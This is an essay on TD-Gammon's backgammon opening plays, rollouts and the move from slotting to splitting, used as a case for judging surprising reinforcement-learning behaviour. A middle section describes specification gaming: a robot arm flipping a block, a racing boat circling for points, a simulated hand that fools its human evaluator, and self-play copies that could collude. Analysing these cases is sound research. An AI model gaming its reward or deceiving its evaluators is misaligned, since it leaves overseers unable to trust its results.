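# TD-Gammon's backgammon plays as a precedent for judging unexpected behaviour in reinforcement learning

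## Backgammon, rollouts and the question the case raises

TD-Gammon is a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM in the early 1990s. It learned by playing against itself and became one of the first well-known successes of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning where a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more of it. For certain opening rolls, the program ranked highest a play that leading experts had abandoned. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reported that a few top players then tried the program's choice in tournaments and did well with it, and that nearly everyone else followed. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto retell the story in the *Applications and Case Studies* chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, writing that the best human players "now play these positions as TD-Gammon does".

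People who cite the episode usually conclude that reinforcement learning can find good solutions that human experts have wrongly ruled out. Whether that is true matters to evaluators of AI systems, who must decide if behaviour that scored well but seems wrong is a better method or exploits a flaw in the scoring. They can simply penalise whatever experts dislike if expert disapproval reliably indicates a flaw, but if experts are often wrong, as the backgammon players supposedly were, that policy trains good ideas out of the system. A case in which somebody eventually checked who was right is therefore very useful, provided the checking was sound. Judging whether it was sound requires a little knowledge of backgammon.

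### The rules that matter

Each player has fifteen checkers on a board of 24 narrow triangles, called points. The players move their checkers in opposite directions according to dice rolls. The winner is the first player to bring all fifteen checkers into their home board, the last quarter of their route, and then take them off ("bear them off"). Each player numbers the points back from the end of their own route, so their home board is points 1 to 6 and their farthest point is the 24-point. One player's 5-point is therefore the other's 20-point. At the start, each player has two checkers on their 24-point, five on their 13-point, three on their 8-point and five on their 6-point.

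Players write a backgammon move as the starting point, a slash and the finishing point. With a roll of 2-1, the play 13/11, 6/5 moves one checker from the 13-point to the 11-point and another from the 6-point to the 5-point.

Two or more checkers on a point "make" it, and the opponent cannot land there. A checker alone on a point is a blot. An opponent who lands on a blot hits it, which sends the checker back to the start, and its owner must bring it back into play before moving anything else. The play 13/11, 6/5 deliberately leaves a blot on the 5-point, which players call slotting. According to Keith's *How to Play the Opening Rolls* (2006), 15 of the opponent's 36 possible rolls hit that blot, which loses the player 20 spaces, but if the opponent misses, 28 of the player's 36 rolls cover it and make the point. The other common use of a 1 is 24/23, which splits the two rearmost checkers.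 Five opening rolls contain a 1, or ace. Two of them, 3-1 and 6-1, are best used to make a point at once. The other three, 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 ("the three ace rolls" for short), leave a choice between slotting and splitting, and TD-Gammon's plays for these rolls differed from the experts'.

The 5-point is worth a risk because it makes it harder for the opponent's two rear checkers to escape and leaves a hit checker one fewer place to re-enter. It also stays valuable for the rest of the game. A player lucky enough to open with a 3-1 can make the point immediately by playing 8/5, 6/5. Keith sampled about 2,500 openings with that roll, mostly by advanced players and experts on an internet server, and 99.9% of them used this play.

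A player who finishes before the opponent has borne off any checkers wins a gammon, worth double. If the loser also has a checker in the farthest quarter of the board, the win is a backgammon, worth triple. Gammons are common enough to shape strategy. In *Rollouts of Opening Moves*, the companion page to Keith's guide, 27.62% of the games the program GNU Backgammon played against itself ended in a gammon or better, and 1.22% in a backgammon.

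A player who has fallen far behind after being hit several times can play a back game, which means holding two points deep in the opponent's home board and waiting for a late hit. A back game depends on timing over many turns, and the programs of the 1990s played it badly. Backgammon also has a doubling cube, which lets either player offer to double the stakes. An opponent who declines loses the current stake, and one who accepts gains the sole right to make the next double. Tesauro left the cube out of TD-Gammon's training and added a doubling formula afterwards.

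### Equity

The value of a position is its equity, the average number of points a player expects to win per game from there. Dahl (1995), in *Rollout Techniques*, gave the version without the doubling cube, on the assumption that both sides play perfectly from that position on:

equity = (wins − losses) + (gammons won − gammons lost) + (backgammons won − backgammons lost)

Each term is a probability. "Wins" covers wins of every kind and "gammons" includes backgammons, so a backgammon adds one point in each of the three brackets and comes to three points, as it should. Keith's figures for the opening 3-1 show the formula at work:

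(.5546 − .4454) + (.1708 − .1150) + (.0071 − .0051) = .1092 + .0558 + .0020 = +.1670

A player who opens with 3-1 at a dollar a point can therefore expect to be about $167 ahead after a thousand such games. Roughly a third of that advantage comes from gammons, so anyone who judged plays by wins alone would get many of them wrong. The 3-1 is the best opening roll. Making the 4-point with a 4-2 is worth +.1234 points per game, and the average opening roll is worth +.0393. Experts' arguments about how to play an awkward roll concern much smaller differences, often a hundredth of a point or less.

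### How a rollout works

Nobody can compute equity exactly for an opening position, so analysts usually estimate it with a rollout. An analyst sets up the position that a candidate play would leave, and a program plays both sides to the end with random dice, choosing the move it rates highest at every turn. The analyst records the result as plus or minus one, two or three points and repeats the process thousands of times from the same position. The average result is the estimate of equity. The analyst then does a second rollout from the position after the rival play, and the play with the higher average is judged better.

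Zare (2002), in *Rollouts*, put the logic into one line:

final equity = initial equity + net luck + net skill

The analyst wants the initial equity but observes only the final result, which also includes net luck, the advantage one side got from the dice, and net skill, the advantage one side gained because the other made more or larger mistakes. A rollout gives the right answer if both average zero, but they behave very differently as the number of games grows.

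The random error in a rollout falls slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of games. Dahl illustrated this with an even race in which gammons cannot happen. One game misses the true equity of zero by a full point, a hundred games leave an error of about 0.1, and reducing the error to 0.01 takes ten thousand. Kit Woolsey, a leading player and analyst, recalled in the online magazine GammOnLine (2000) that when he first had a program to do rollouts, he rolled out every opening play 1,296 times. For a 4-2, the play 13/9, 13/11 came out slightly ahead of making the 4-point, but more than 5,000 games showed that the result was a fluke.

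Variance reduction reaches the same precision with fewer games by estimating the luck in each one and subtracting it. *Variance Reduction* (Montgomery, 2000) works through an endgame with only two rolls left. Blue wins at once with doubles, which come up one time in six. Otherwise White rolls, and Blue wins if White fails to finish, which happens one time in four. Blue's true chance is therefore 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/4, or 37.5%. Doubles lift Blue from 37.5% to 100%, so the luck in that roll is +62.5. Any other roll drops Blue to 25%, a luck of −12.5. Blue then gains 75 if White fails and loses 25 if White finishes. Subtracting the luck from the result gives 37.5 in every case: 100 − 62.5 after doubles, 100 − (−12.5 + 75) after White fails, and 0 − (−12.5 − 25) after White finishes. A single game is therefore enough when the luck estimates are perfect.

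Real programs estimate luck imperfectly, but because they measure each roll against the average of all 36, the estimates average zero however inaccurate they are. Bad estimates make the rollout converge more slowly but don't change the number it converges to. Montgomery ran the example with the signs of the luck values reversed, and after thirty games the average was 35.83%, close to the true value. In ordinary use, he estimated that one game with the luck adjustment was worth about 25 without it.

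Keith's figures for opening plays come from rollouts. GNU Backgammon played nearly every candidate 46,656 times, which is 36 × 36 × 36, so that each sequence of first three rolls had equal weight. The standard error was less than 0.001, and the work took over seven months of computing. For an opening 3-2, the two best plays scored +.0053 and +.0052, a gap well within the error, so the rollouts could not show which was better.

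The other shortcut, truncation, stops each game after a set number of rolls and takes the program's own evaluation of the position as the result. Dahl, who wrote the commercial program Jellyfish, used it to compare two plays from one of his own games. Stopping after seven rolls gave values of −0.055 and −0.167. Full games gave −0.077 and −0.194, but took twenty times as much computing time. Both truncated figures were too high by more than 0.02, but the gap between the plays was almost the same, at 0.112 with truncation and 0.117 in full games. Truncation is faster, but the program's errors in evaluating the stopping positions directly affect the result. The GNU Backgammon manual describes this as exchanging sampling error for systematic error.

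### What more games cannot remove

Systematic error is the error that would remain after infinitely many games. Zare called the value a rollout approaches its "rollout limit", which is the value of the position when the program plays against itself. Dahl defined equity assuming perfect players, but a rollout uses two copies of one imperfect player. If that player handles one side of the position worse than the other, net skill never averages out.

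One of Zare's tests shows that a precise estimate can be misleading. He chose a position in which one side had almost no decisions to make. Almost any mistake would therefore come from the other side and lower that side's equity, so a higher figure meant better play. The commercial program Snowie, at its deepest search setting, estimated the equity at between 0.525 and 0.542. Jellyfish estimated it at 0.464, with a margin of only 0.004 after 9,000 games. Jellyfish's result had the narrowest error bar but was the furthest from the truth, because the program played positions of that type poorly and running more games narrowed the margin without correcting its play.

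An even clearer case comes from the very end of a game, where exact tables give the right answer. The decision was whether to redouble now or wait a turn. According to the table, redoubling was worth 0.815 and waiting 0.775. Snowie's rollout, with the cube in play, gave 0.812 for redoubling and 0.827 for waiting. Zare traced the error to the copy of Snowie playing the opponent, which would wrongly accept a double one turn later and so made waiting look better than it was. He later found one setting that gave the right decision, by stopping the games before that blunder could happen. In a newsgroup post Zare reminded players that "rollouts tell you how the bot plays against itself".

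Experts still had decent grounds for trusting rollouts. TD-Gammon chose between moves at master level even though, as Tesauro acknowledged, its own equity estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more. He explained that the candidate moves lead to similar positions, so the program misvalues them all by about the same amount and the errors cancel when it compares them. The same applies to rollouts of two similar plays.

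Errors cancel much less reliably when the plays lead to different kinds of game, as slotting and splitting may. A player who slots and gets hit has three checkers back instead of two, and will more often end up in a back game. Woolsey, in GammOnLine, thought it quite possible that the programs' poor handling of back games was enough to reverse the order of the two plays for an opening 2-1. He also worried more generally that the programs might favour races and direct attacks because they played those well. Self-play would then keep reinforcing a preference that came from their weakness at other kinds of game. He considered the matter open in 2000.

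### Three explanations for a surprising score

The same problem arises for AI systems in general. The objective is what the designers want, and the proxy is the score they use to train or grade the system. Specification gaming means scoring well on the proxy without achieving the objective, which researchers also call reward hacking when it arises in training. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) described a robot arm that was meant to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm turned the block upside down instead. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning* describes a boat in a racing game that circled a harbour, repeatedly catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) analyses mathematically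 when optimising a proxy can make behaviour worse.

When a program's surprising play gets a high score, there are three possibilities. The play may be right and the experts mistaken, which is how people usually tell the TD-Gammon story. The score may estimate the right quantity, points won at backgammon, but be too high. Or the score may be accurate but measure the wrong thing, as it did with the robot arm. The bottom of the block really was high off the table, and a thousand repetitions would have confirmed it.

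An evaluator has to handle these cases differently. A stronger program or a better rollout can separate a good play from a misjudged one, because both cases concern the same quantity. Greater accuracy does not help against specification gaming, because flipping the block would still score well even if its height were measured perfectly. There the evaluator needs an independent check, one that does not share the errors of the system that produced the solution, and the check has to address the objective itself. The exact endgame table provided an independent check on Snowie's redoubling decision. A rollout by the program that proposed the play is a much weaker check, because the program uses the same judgement to choose the moves for both sides.

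Human approval, the obvious alternative, is also a proxy. Krakovna and colleagues also described a simulated hand that was meant to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the person giving feedback believed it had succeeded. They placed the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol and which startled experts, and wrote that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". That may be too pessimistic for particular cases, since a person can check where the red block is.

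Backgammon is unusually easy to evaluate in one respect, because its rules define winning and the proxy therefore almost matches the objective. But TD-Gammon trained without the doubling cube or the triple value of a backgammon, and both matter to money players. The line between a misjudged play and a gamed score also depends on what the score is for. Waiting to redouble earns more against Snowie, so it is the correct decision for a player trying to beat Snowie, but the rollout is a bad proxy for someone who wants to know the best play against a sound opponent.

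## Two programs for one game, trained on expert choices and on results

Before TD-Gammon, Tesauro built Neurogammon, which won the backgammon championship at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. Both programs used a neural network to score the position that each legal move would lead to, then played the move with the best score. Neurogammon learned from records of expert games to prefer the moves the experts had chosen, while TD-Gammon learned from which side won. Tesauro designed TD-Gammon partly to compare these two methods, and he also trained pairs of networks that differed only in what they learned from. The two programs are therefore a fairly clean natural experiment on what a learning system loses by copying people.

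### Copying an expert's moves

Tesauro and Sejnowski, in *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, trained a network on a large set of positions that an expert had scored. Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, trained a later network using only the expert's choice of move. He adjusted the network until it scored the expert's move above the other legal moves, using backpropagation, a standard procedure that works out how much each adjustable number in a network contributed to an error.

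With this method the expert never has to say how good a position is, but the procedure doesn't check whether the expert's choice is right. If the expert habitually misplays some type of position, the training pushes the network toward the same mistake.

### The network's inputs and outputs

The simplest version of TD-Gammon's network received 198 numbers describing the board. Each of the 24 points had four inputs for each player. Three marked the presence of one, two or three checkers, and the fourth gave the number beyond three. Besides these 192 inputs, six others recorded hit checkers waiting to re-enter, checkers already borne off, and whose turn it was. Tesauro called this the raw board because it included no backgammon concepts, such as the chance that an opponent will hit a blot.

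The inputs fed a middle layer of "hidden" units, up to 40 in the early experiments. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and squashes the total to a value between 0 and 1. The hidden layer lets the network take context into account. The 7-point, for instance, is a useful block early in the game but a liability once the player has brought the other checkers home. A network without hidden units has to give the 7-point the same value in both situations.

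The four outputs estimated the chances that White would win a single game (p1), that White would win a gammon (p2), and that Black would do the same (p3 and p4). White's equity is then

p1 + 2p2 − p3 − 2p4

This is the usual formula with single wins and gammons counted separately, but it omits backgammons, which Tesauro thought too rare to include. The network picked the move that made the figure largest when White was to play and smallest when Black was.

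### Learning from who won

A typical game lasts 50 to 60 moves, counting both sides, and the result arrives only at the end. The learner therefore needs some way to work out which of the earlier positions it had misjudged. Tesauro used TD(λ), a method that Richard Sutton had published in 1988. "TD" stands for temporal difference, the difference between one prediction and the next. After each move the program changed its weights by this rule:

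w(t+1) − w(t) = α × [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t

w stands for the weights, so the left side is the change in them. Y(t) is the network's prediction for the position at step t. The bracket is positive if the new position looks better for White than the previous one did, which suggests the previous prediction was too low. The gradient ∇Y(k) shows which way to change each weight to raise the prediction for position k. The factor λ^(t−k) spreads the correction back over earlier positions, with less effect the further back they are. Tesauro set λ to 0.7, so the latest position got the full correction, the one before it 0.7 of that, and the one before that 0.49. The learning rate α, which he set to 0.1, kept each change small. The network had four outputs, and the program added up the changes calculated for each.

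At the end of a game there is no next prediction, so the program used the actual result, z, instead. The term in brackets became z − Y(f), where Y(f) is the prediction for the final position.

Suppose a network with a single output gives White a 0.50 chance of winning at position 1 and 0.60 at position 2, one move later, but White then loses, so z = 0. The first step pushes the prediction for position 1 up in proportion to 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. The last step has a difference of 0 − 0.60 = −0.60, which pushes position 2 down by 0.60 and position 1 down by 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.42. The net push on position 1 is 0.10 − 0.42 = −0.32, so the loss more than cancels the earlier upward push. Multiplying by α then reduces the pushes on both positions to a tenth.

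If λ is 1, the successive differences add up to z minus the original prediction, so training moves each position's prediction directly toward the final result. If λ is 0, training moves each prediction only toward the next one. *PureTD* (Strehl, 2026) reports that Tesauro later found that zero did about as well as small positive values with half the computation per step, and that he used it for most of TD-Gammon's subsequent training.

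The network chose the moves for both sides from the start, when its weights were random and a game could last thousands of moves. Apart from the rules, the only outside information it received was each game's result, which is one bit, or two counting gammons. Tesauro reasoned that training several thousand weights, at four to eight bits each, would therefore take tens of thousands of games. This was roughly right for the smaller networks, but the largest, with 40 hidden units, took 200,000 games and two weeks on an IBM workstation.

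### The comparison

Tesauro trained one group of networks on expert choices in more than 15,000 positions where the two sides could still hit or block each other. Both groups had the same raw-board inputs. He then compared the groups on two measures, which gave opposite results.

The expert-trained networks picked the right move more often on 500 test positions, but the self-play networks did better in actual games, so an evaluator who had only the expert's answers would have kept the weaker network. The best self-play network won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems, while the best expert-trained network won 59.4%. Each figure comes from 10,000 games and should be accurate to within a percentage point. The self-play network also won 55% of 10,000 games against the expert-trained one. Tesauro had already noted that a similar test favoured expert-trained networks,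 because they could pick up "consistently wrong or arbitrary stylistic preferences".

The same self-play network drew level with Neurogammon, at 50% each over 10,000 games. Neurogammon had an extra advantage, because Tesauro had given it hand-made features: inputs that computed things a strong player looks for, such as the strength of a blockade. The obvious next step was to give those features to a self-play network as well. In the conference version of the work, also titled *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro reported that a network with the features, 80 hidden units and more than 300,000 training games won 73% against Gammontool and nearly 60% against Neurogammon. That gives four results against the same opponent:

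| Trained on | Raw board only | With Neurogammon's features |
|---|---|---|
| Expert choices | 59.4% | 65% (Neurogammon) |
| Results of self-play | 66.2% | 73% |

Switching from expert choices to results added seven or eight percentage points, and adding the features added six or seven. The comparison in the right-hand column is looser, since the self-play network there was larger and trained for longer than the one on the raw board. But human knowledge in the inputs seems to have helped about as much as the change in training. Every version of TD-Gammon from 1.0 on included the features, so the program that impressed the masters always used some human concepts.

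### Results against masters

In late 1991 version 1.0 played 51 games against Malcolm Davis and two former world champions, Bill Robertie and Paul Magriel. It lost 13 points in all, or about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.0 had more training and looked ahead to the opponent's possible replies. It lost 7 points over 38 exhibition games at the 1992 World Cup of Backgammon. By 1993 version 2.1 had played 40 games against Robertie and lost by one point, after leading until the final game.

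These results are weak evidence of steady progress. Even if each game were worth only one point, the standard error over 40 games would be about 0.16 points per game, and gammons and the doubling cube make it larger. The improvement from −0.25 to −0.025 could easily be luck. Robertie's judgement is probably more informative. He estimated that version 1.0 would lose 0.2 to 0.25 points per game to world-class players and that version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point of the best of them. On his scale, most commercial programs of the time lost well over a point per game.

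### Was the expert the ceiling?

The results only partly support the conclusion that human labels limited Neurogammon and that learning from results removed that limit. Tesauro estimated that human experts would win about 75% of games against Gammontool. The network trained on expert choices won 59.4%, well short of the people it was copying, so the expert's mistakes can't have been the main thing holding it back.

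A more likely limit is the amount of data. At 50 or more positions per game, 200,000 games supply over ten million positions, compared with about 15,000 from the expert. Another is the expert's style, which didn't suit the network. The expert liked to build blockades, which often led to back games or to long standoffs between two walls of blocking points, and the network evaluated both badly. A move that is right for an expert can be wrong for a program that plays the resulting positions poorly. The self-play network avoided many of these positions by running and attacking, and by splitting its back checkers early.

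This explains how the self-play network could win more games without understanding backgammon better than the expert. It also fits Woolsey's worry that programs favour the kinds of game they play well. The network's tendency to split is therefore not, on its own, good evidence that splitting is best.

TD-Gammon's hand-made features drew on experts' concepts, but the program could still learn to choose different moves from the experts. Training can give an unhelpful feature a small weight, whereas a network trained on expert choices learns to reproduce the experts' mistakes. The experiment could not show that self-play would reach master level without those concepts. With only the raw board as input, self-play had reached a strong intermediate level.

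Strehl has now shown that self-play from the raw board can go much further. Strehl's program, PureTD, learned entirely from self-play, with a raw-board encoding much like Tesauro's plus a few inputs for the doubling cube. It had four hidden layers and about 563,000 weights, and trained on roughly 250 million games in about 70 hours on one workstation. According to eXtreme Gammon, a leading commercial program, PureTD lost an average of 0.0016 points per decision, well inside the range that players regard as superhuman. It also beat GNU Backgammon by 0.085 points per game over ten million games when neither program looked ahead. So the main limits on Tesauro's raw-board network were its size, training and computing budget.

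Learning from a teacher can work well when the teacher is strong and can label positions without tiring. In 2026, the developers of three other backgammon programs reported that self-play had stalled and switched to training on evaluations from GNU Backgammon. Some of them may have stopped self-play too early, because Strehl's program also seemed to stall, then gained another 0.003 to 0.007 points per game from 500 million more games. One of the three, Chris Whittington's Backgammon-NN, learned from 22.5 million labelled positions and loses 0.113 points per game to its teacher, though the teacher looks two moves ahead and the student doesn't. Whether a student can surpass its labels matters much more when the labels are human approval, as in much of modern AI training, because there is no test comparable to playing ten million games that would show whether the student or the human is right.

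### Why dice help

Learning from results has its own weakness, because if both sides of a self-play game neglect the same good plan, no game exposes the mistake. The proofs that TD(λ) converges on correct predictions covered only simple linear systems that weren't choosing their own moves. Tesauro worried that his program might settle on predictions and moves that were consistent with each other but poor.

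Tesauro thought the dice were a large part of why this didn't happen. Random rolls carry the games into many positions, including ones that neither side would have aimed for. In a game without dice, he argued, a self-taught program could explore a narrow set of positions and develop "some horrible strategy" that works when it plays itself. Researchers had already found problems of this kind in checkers and Go. The dice, together with the rule that pieces move only forward unless hit, also ensure that even random play eventually finishes, so the network always gets a result to learn from. They also make the value of a position change gradually as the position changes, which is easier for a network to learn than the abrupt switches between win, draw and loss in chess.

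A chess experiment gives some support to this. *KnightCap*, named after the chess program it describes, reports that self-play produced many nearly identical games. The program began with only values for the pieces. *TDLeaf(lambda)* reports that after 600 games against itself, it lost 89–11 to a version that had learned from half as many games against opponents on an internet chess server. But 600 games is far fewer than TD-Gammon's 200,000, so the test is better evidence about short runs of self-play than about dice. Strehl provides stronger evidence, having found little benefit in adding deliberate exploration to backgammon self-play because the rolls already provided the variety.

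### Hill-climbing without TD learning

In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998), Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair of Brandeis University tested whether backgammon suits self-play so well that the learning method hardly matters. They replaced TD learning with about the crudest method available. They started with a network of 20 hidden units whose 3,980 weights were all set to zero. They made a challenger by adding random noise to the weights and had it play the current champion. The games came in pairs, with the same dice and the sides swapped, to reduce the effect of luck. If the challenger won three games out of four, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. They later raised the threshold to five out of six, and then to seven out of eight.

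The method computes no gradients, doesn't predict who will win and can't tell which move lost a game. But after 100,000 rounds it had produced a player that won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a benchmark program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The best players reached about 45%. Only one of ten further runs with the same settings produced a competitive player. When the standard that challengers had to meet was raised only after they were succeeding often enough, all ten runs worked.

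Pollack and Blair attributed the success to two things. First, self-play always supplies an opponent of the right strength. When they trained against a fixed opponent, progress against a weak one was fast but then slowed, and progress against a strong one was very slow at first. Training against the current champion worked better than either. Second, the losing side in backgammon keeps a chance of winning for a long time. They estimated the odds in positions from their network's own games and found that, while the sides could still hit each other, each usually had between a 15% and an 85% chance of winning. Most moves can therefore affect the result, which gives the network something to learn from. They doubted that randomness alone was enough. Monopoly also has dice, but an early lead there tends to grow.

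They also worried about a subtler failure, which they called a "mediocre stable state". Two copies of a learner can both avoid correction by steering for draws or by taking turns losing on purpose, and neither improves. Such collusion is hard to sustain in backgammon because there are no draws and a poor early move seldom loses the game.

In an earlier paper, *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair had called Tesauro's learning method "non-essential" and judged their players about as strong as his 1992 networks. By 1998 they granted that TD learning gave "some advantage". Tesauro's reply in the journal, *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”* (1998), showed that the advantage was large. He had run his old networks against Pubeval for 10,000 games each, and they won 50.7% with 10 hidden units, 55.7% with 20 and 60.2% with 40. The 20-unit network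 is the fair comparison with Pollack and Blair's 40% to 45%. It was at a slight disadvantage because it sometimes played for gammons, while the test counted only wins. Tesauro put the gap at 400 to 550 points on the rating scale that tournament players use, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

He suggested that hill-climbing had learned only the linear part of the game, in which a checker on a given point has a fixed value regardless of the rest of the board. Pubeval is linear, so a network that had learned to use context should have beaten it. When he repeated the experiment, his best player won 41% of its games against Pubeval, and its weights were still so small that its hidden units behaved almost linearly. He called this a working hypothesis, but it fits what he had seen in TD-Gammon, which also learned the linear part first. A player that has learned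 only that part is better than a typical human beginner.

On balance, the reply successfully rebuts the claim that the two methods reached similar strength, but not the argument that backgammon is unusually forgiving. A crude method can do well because simple rules of thumb work well in backgammon and the dice give both sides a chance of winning. Tesauro expected such rules to be much less useful in chess and Go.

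The dice in backgammon vary the positions that come up in self-play, but the program still chooses the moves, so it gets little practice at plans it wrongly rates as poor. PureTD is far stronger than TD-Gammon was, yet it still has trouble with back games. In about two games per million, it and its opponent reached a complicated back game that neither program could evaluate accurately, and both kept redoubling. This raised the stakes so high that Strehl had to cap the result of each game at 128 points to get a usable average.

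## How experts moved from slotting to splitting

TD-Gammon's preference for splitting became famous because strong players adopted it. The record up to 1995 shows that splitting was an old play that had gone out of fashion, and that fewer players returned to it than Tesauro reported. Those who did seem mostly to have trusted the programs' rollouts. Their adoption of the play is therefore weaker evidence in the program's favour than people who cite the episode tend to assume when they treat it as independent confirmation from experts who had ruled the play out.

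### What each play gains and risks

With all three ace rolls, players normally use the larger number to bring a checker down from the 13-point, so the disagreement is about how to play the 1. The checker lands on the 11-point with a 2-1, the 9-point with a 4-1 and the 8-point with a 5-1. There it works as a builder, a spare checker that can help make a new point next turn.

Slotting with 6/5 starts the 5-point, the most valuable open point, and takes a checker off the 6-point, where five are stacked inefficiently. Fifteen rolls hit the blot on the 5-point, and the builder may be exposed too. After a 2-1, the builder on the 11-point adds no hitting rolls, because only a 6-4 reaches it and a 6-4 already hits the blot on the 5-point. A 5-1 leaves no second blot. After a 4-1, however, a 6-2 or a 5-3 hits the builder on the 9-point, which brings the number of hitting rolls to 19.

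Splitting with 24/23 is less ambitious than slotting. Robertie's *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls* (2006) described it as gaining a little while risking very little. The two separated checkers cover more of the area where the opponent wants to bring builders, and they have more ways to make an advanced anchor, a point well forward in the opponent's home board where a hit checker can always land. The opponent can attack them, but only by hitting on points too deep to be much use early in the game. Writers who disliked the split argued that the two checkers on the 24-point are already an anchor. Cooke and Bradshaw's 1974 book, which Keith quotes in discussing the 5-1, called the risks of separating them "serious" and the rewards "slight".

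A slot adds less when the builder is more useful. Robertie counted 30 rolls out of 36 that make a good blocking point after 13/9 without a slot. A checker on the 11-point adds only a couple of such rolls, and a fourth checker on the 8-point adds almost none. A player with a 4-1 therefore has the least reason to slot and the most ways to get hit. Anyone with a board could have worked this out in the 1970s, but top players at the time slotted with a 4-1 almost as automatically as with the other two rolls.

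### Splitting before the programs

According to Robertie, players had accepted 13/11, 24/23 as the way to play a 2-1 for at least a century and a half before the 1970s. They could see that slotting was risky but couldn't measure whether the risk was worth taking.

Backgammon boomed in the 1960s and 1970s, when Prince Alexis Obolensky promoted it energetically. Chess players who joined the New York clubs began to treat it as a game of structure as well as a race. In their "pure" style, they tried to build a prime as quickly as possible. A prime is a row of adjacent points that traps the checkers behind it, and slotting the 5-point was the natural way to begin one. The pure players became the stars of the era. Robertie wrote that by the end of the 1970s, a player could enter a tournament and never see anyone split with an ace roll.

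Robertie (1983) documented this fashion in *In the Beginning*, which recorded the opening moves of 16 top players in matches from the previous four years. They slotted 100% of the time with a 2-1 or a 5-1, and 98% of the time with a 4-1. These percentages must count plays rather than players, since one player in 16 would be more than 6%, but he didn't give the number of games. The players included Magriel, Woolsey and Robertie himself, so the experts who later did most to assess TD-Gammon had all been slotters.

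The players had not necessarily concluded that splitting was bad. Robertie noted in the same article that most authors called the two plays equally strong. He named one exception, Barclay Cooke, who argued vehemently against breaking the anchor without good cause. Robertie was surprised by how completely the players agreed.

The older books that Keith quotes also treated the choice as fairly open. In their 1969 book, Obolensky and James supported the split with a 2-1. Jacoby and Crawford (1970) called it "quite good" with a 5-1. Magriel, who a few years later was on the panel that slotted every time, wrote in 1976 that slotting with a 5-1 was not necessarily better or worse than splitting, and warned learners that it led to more difficult games.

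Top players had stopped splitting, and some looked down on it. The Gammon Press, which publishes Robertie's books, says people saw the older style of play as "antiquated and wimpy". But only some top players had argued that the split was a mistake, and nobody had shown that it was, so "ruled out" is too strong.

Tesauro also overstated how long slotting had been in fashion. He wrote in 1995 that it had been the near-universal choice of experts "over the last 30 years", or since 1965. But authors were still recommending the split in 1969 and 1970, and Robertie dates the near-unanimity from the late 1970s to the early 1990s, about 15 years. Before that, splitting had been standard for much longer.

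Backgammon players saw the split as the revival of an older play. The Hoosier Backgammon Club's *HBC Newsletter* (1994) called 13/11, 24/23 the "conservative" play. In the newsgroup post *opening 2-1 / 4-1* (2000), Slayton, who was returning to the game, quoted a book by Woolsey and Hal Heinrich as saying that modern theory "has resurrected the early split". This surprised Slayton, who had learned to slot from one of Cooke's books.

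TD-Gammon therefore added a numerical judgment on a choice that people had long argued about. This was still useful, because players previously had no good way to measure the risk of slotting. But the earlier debate makes the episode a poor example of a machine finding a move that humans couldn't see or had refuted.

This history also complicates the claim that human evaluators would have rejected the program's play. A panel of experts in 1983 would probably have marked the split as inferior. Obolensky and James would have approved it in 1969, and either play would have been acceptable by the standards of Magriel's book. Expert approval, used as a test of surprising behaviour, reflects the opinion of a particular time, and in backgammon that opinion reversed twice within about 25 years.

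### How the verdict spread

Robertie played 31 games against TD-Gammon in October 1991 and published his annotated record of them in 1993. His 1992 article in the magazine *Inside Backgammon* included a rollout by the program in which splitting the back checkers did better than slotting. Tesauro wrote that top players then tried the split and did well with it in tournaments, but he did not name the players or the tournaments.

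According to Robertie's later account, many players switched at once simply because they assumed that a computer's answer had to be correct. Some leading players held out because they suspected that the programs' poor back games were distorting the comparison.

The experts were copying a program that was weaker than they were. Robertie's article assessed version 1.0, which he rated clearly below world-class players. Its advice could still be useful because a rollout only needs to rank two plays correctly. Players had already had good experience with Expert Backgammon, a commercial program that, according to Tesauro, did not play at expert level. He reported a consensus that such programs gave trustworthy rollouts in most "normal" positions "without too much contact", where the two sides can't interfere with each other much. A slot that gets hit tends to produce a position with more contact.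 For TD-Gammon, however, Tesauro said that experts were willing to trust the results "virtually all the time".

TD-Gammon's reputation for independence may have helped persuade experts to switch from slotting to splitting, since players who believed it had no human habits had an extra reason to take its plays seriously. Backgammon Galore's *Learning from the Machine* quotes Robertie telling readers that the program "has no human knowledge built into it". This was not true of version 1.0, which used hand-made features, but the mistake probably matters little for the opening because those features did not tell the network whether to slot.

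By early 1994 the new advice was familiar enough to joke about. That February, Woolsey and Jeremy Bagai played a match and annotated it for other players. According to *Kit Woolsey vs. Jeremy Bagai*, Tesauro contributed TD-Gammon's top three choices for each play, with its estimated equities. The notes also include comments attributed to the program, which Tesauro presumably wrote.

Bagai opened one game with a 2-1 and split. Woolsey and Bagai, in *Woolsey-Bagai Match*, give these estimates for the three best plays:

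| Play with an opening 2-1 | TD-Gammon's estimate, 1994 |
|---|---|
| 24/23, 13/11 (split) | +.006 |
| 13/11, 6/5 (slot) | −.012 |
| 24/21 | −.020 |

The comment congratulated Bagai on having "finally learned the errors of your previous ways". The supposed error was worth .018 points, or $18 over a thousand such games at a dollar a point.

These are direct estimates rather than rollouts, and they ignore ownership of the doubling cube. Small differences between them may not be reliable. In the bottom row, 24/21 is only .008 behind the slot, but Woolsey, who had seen rollouts from three programs, wrote a year later that only the slot and the split were serious contenders. If he was right, the program probably rated the slot too low, 24/21 too high, or both.

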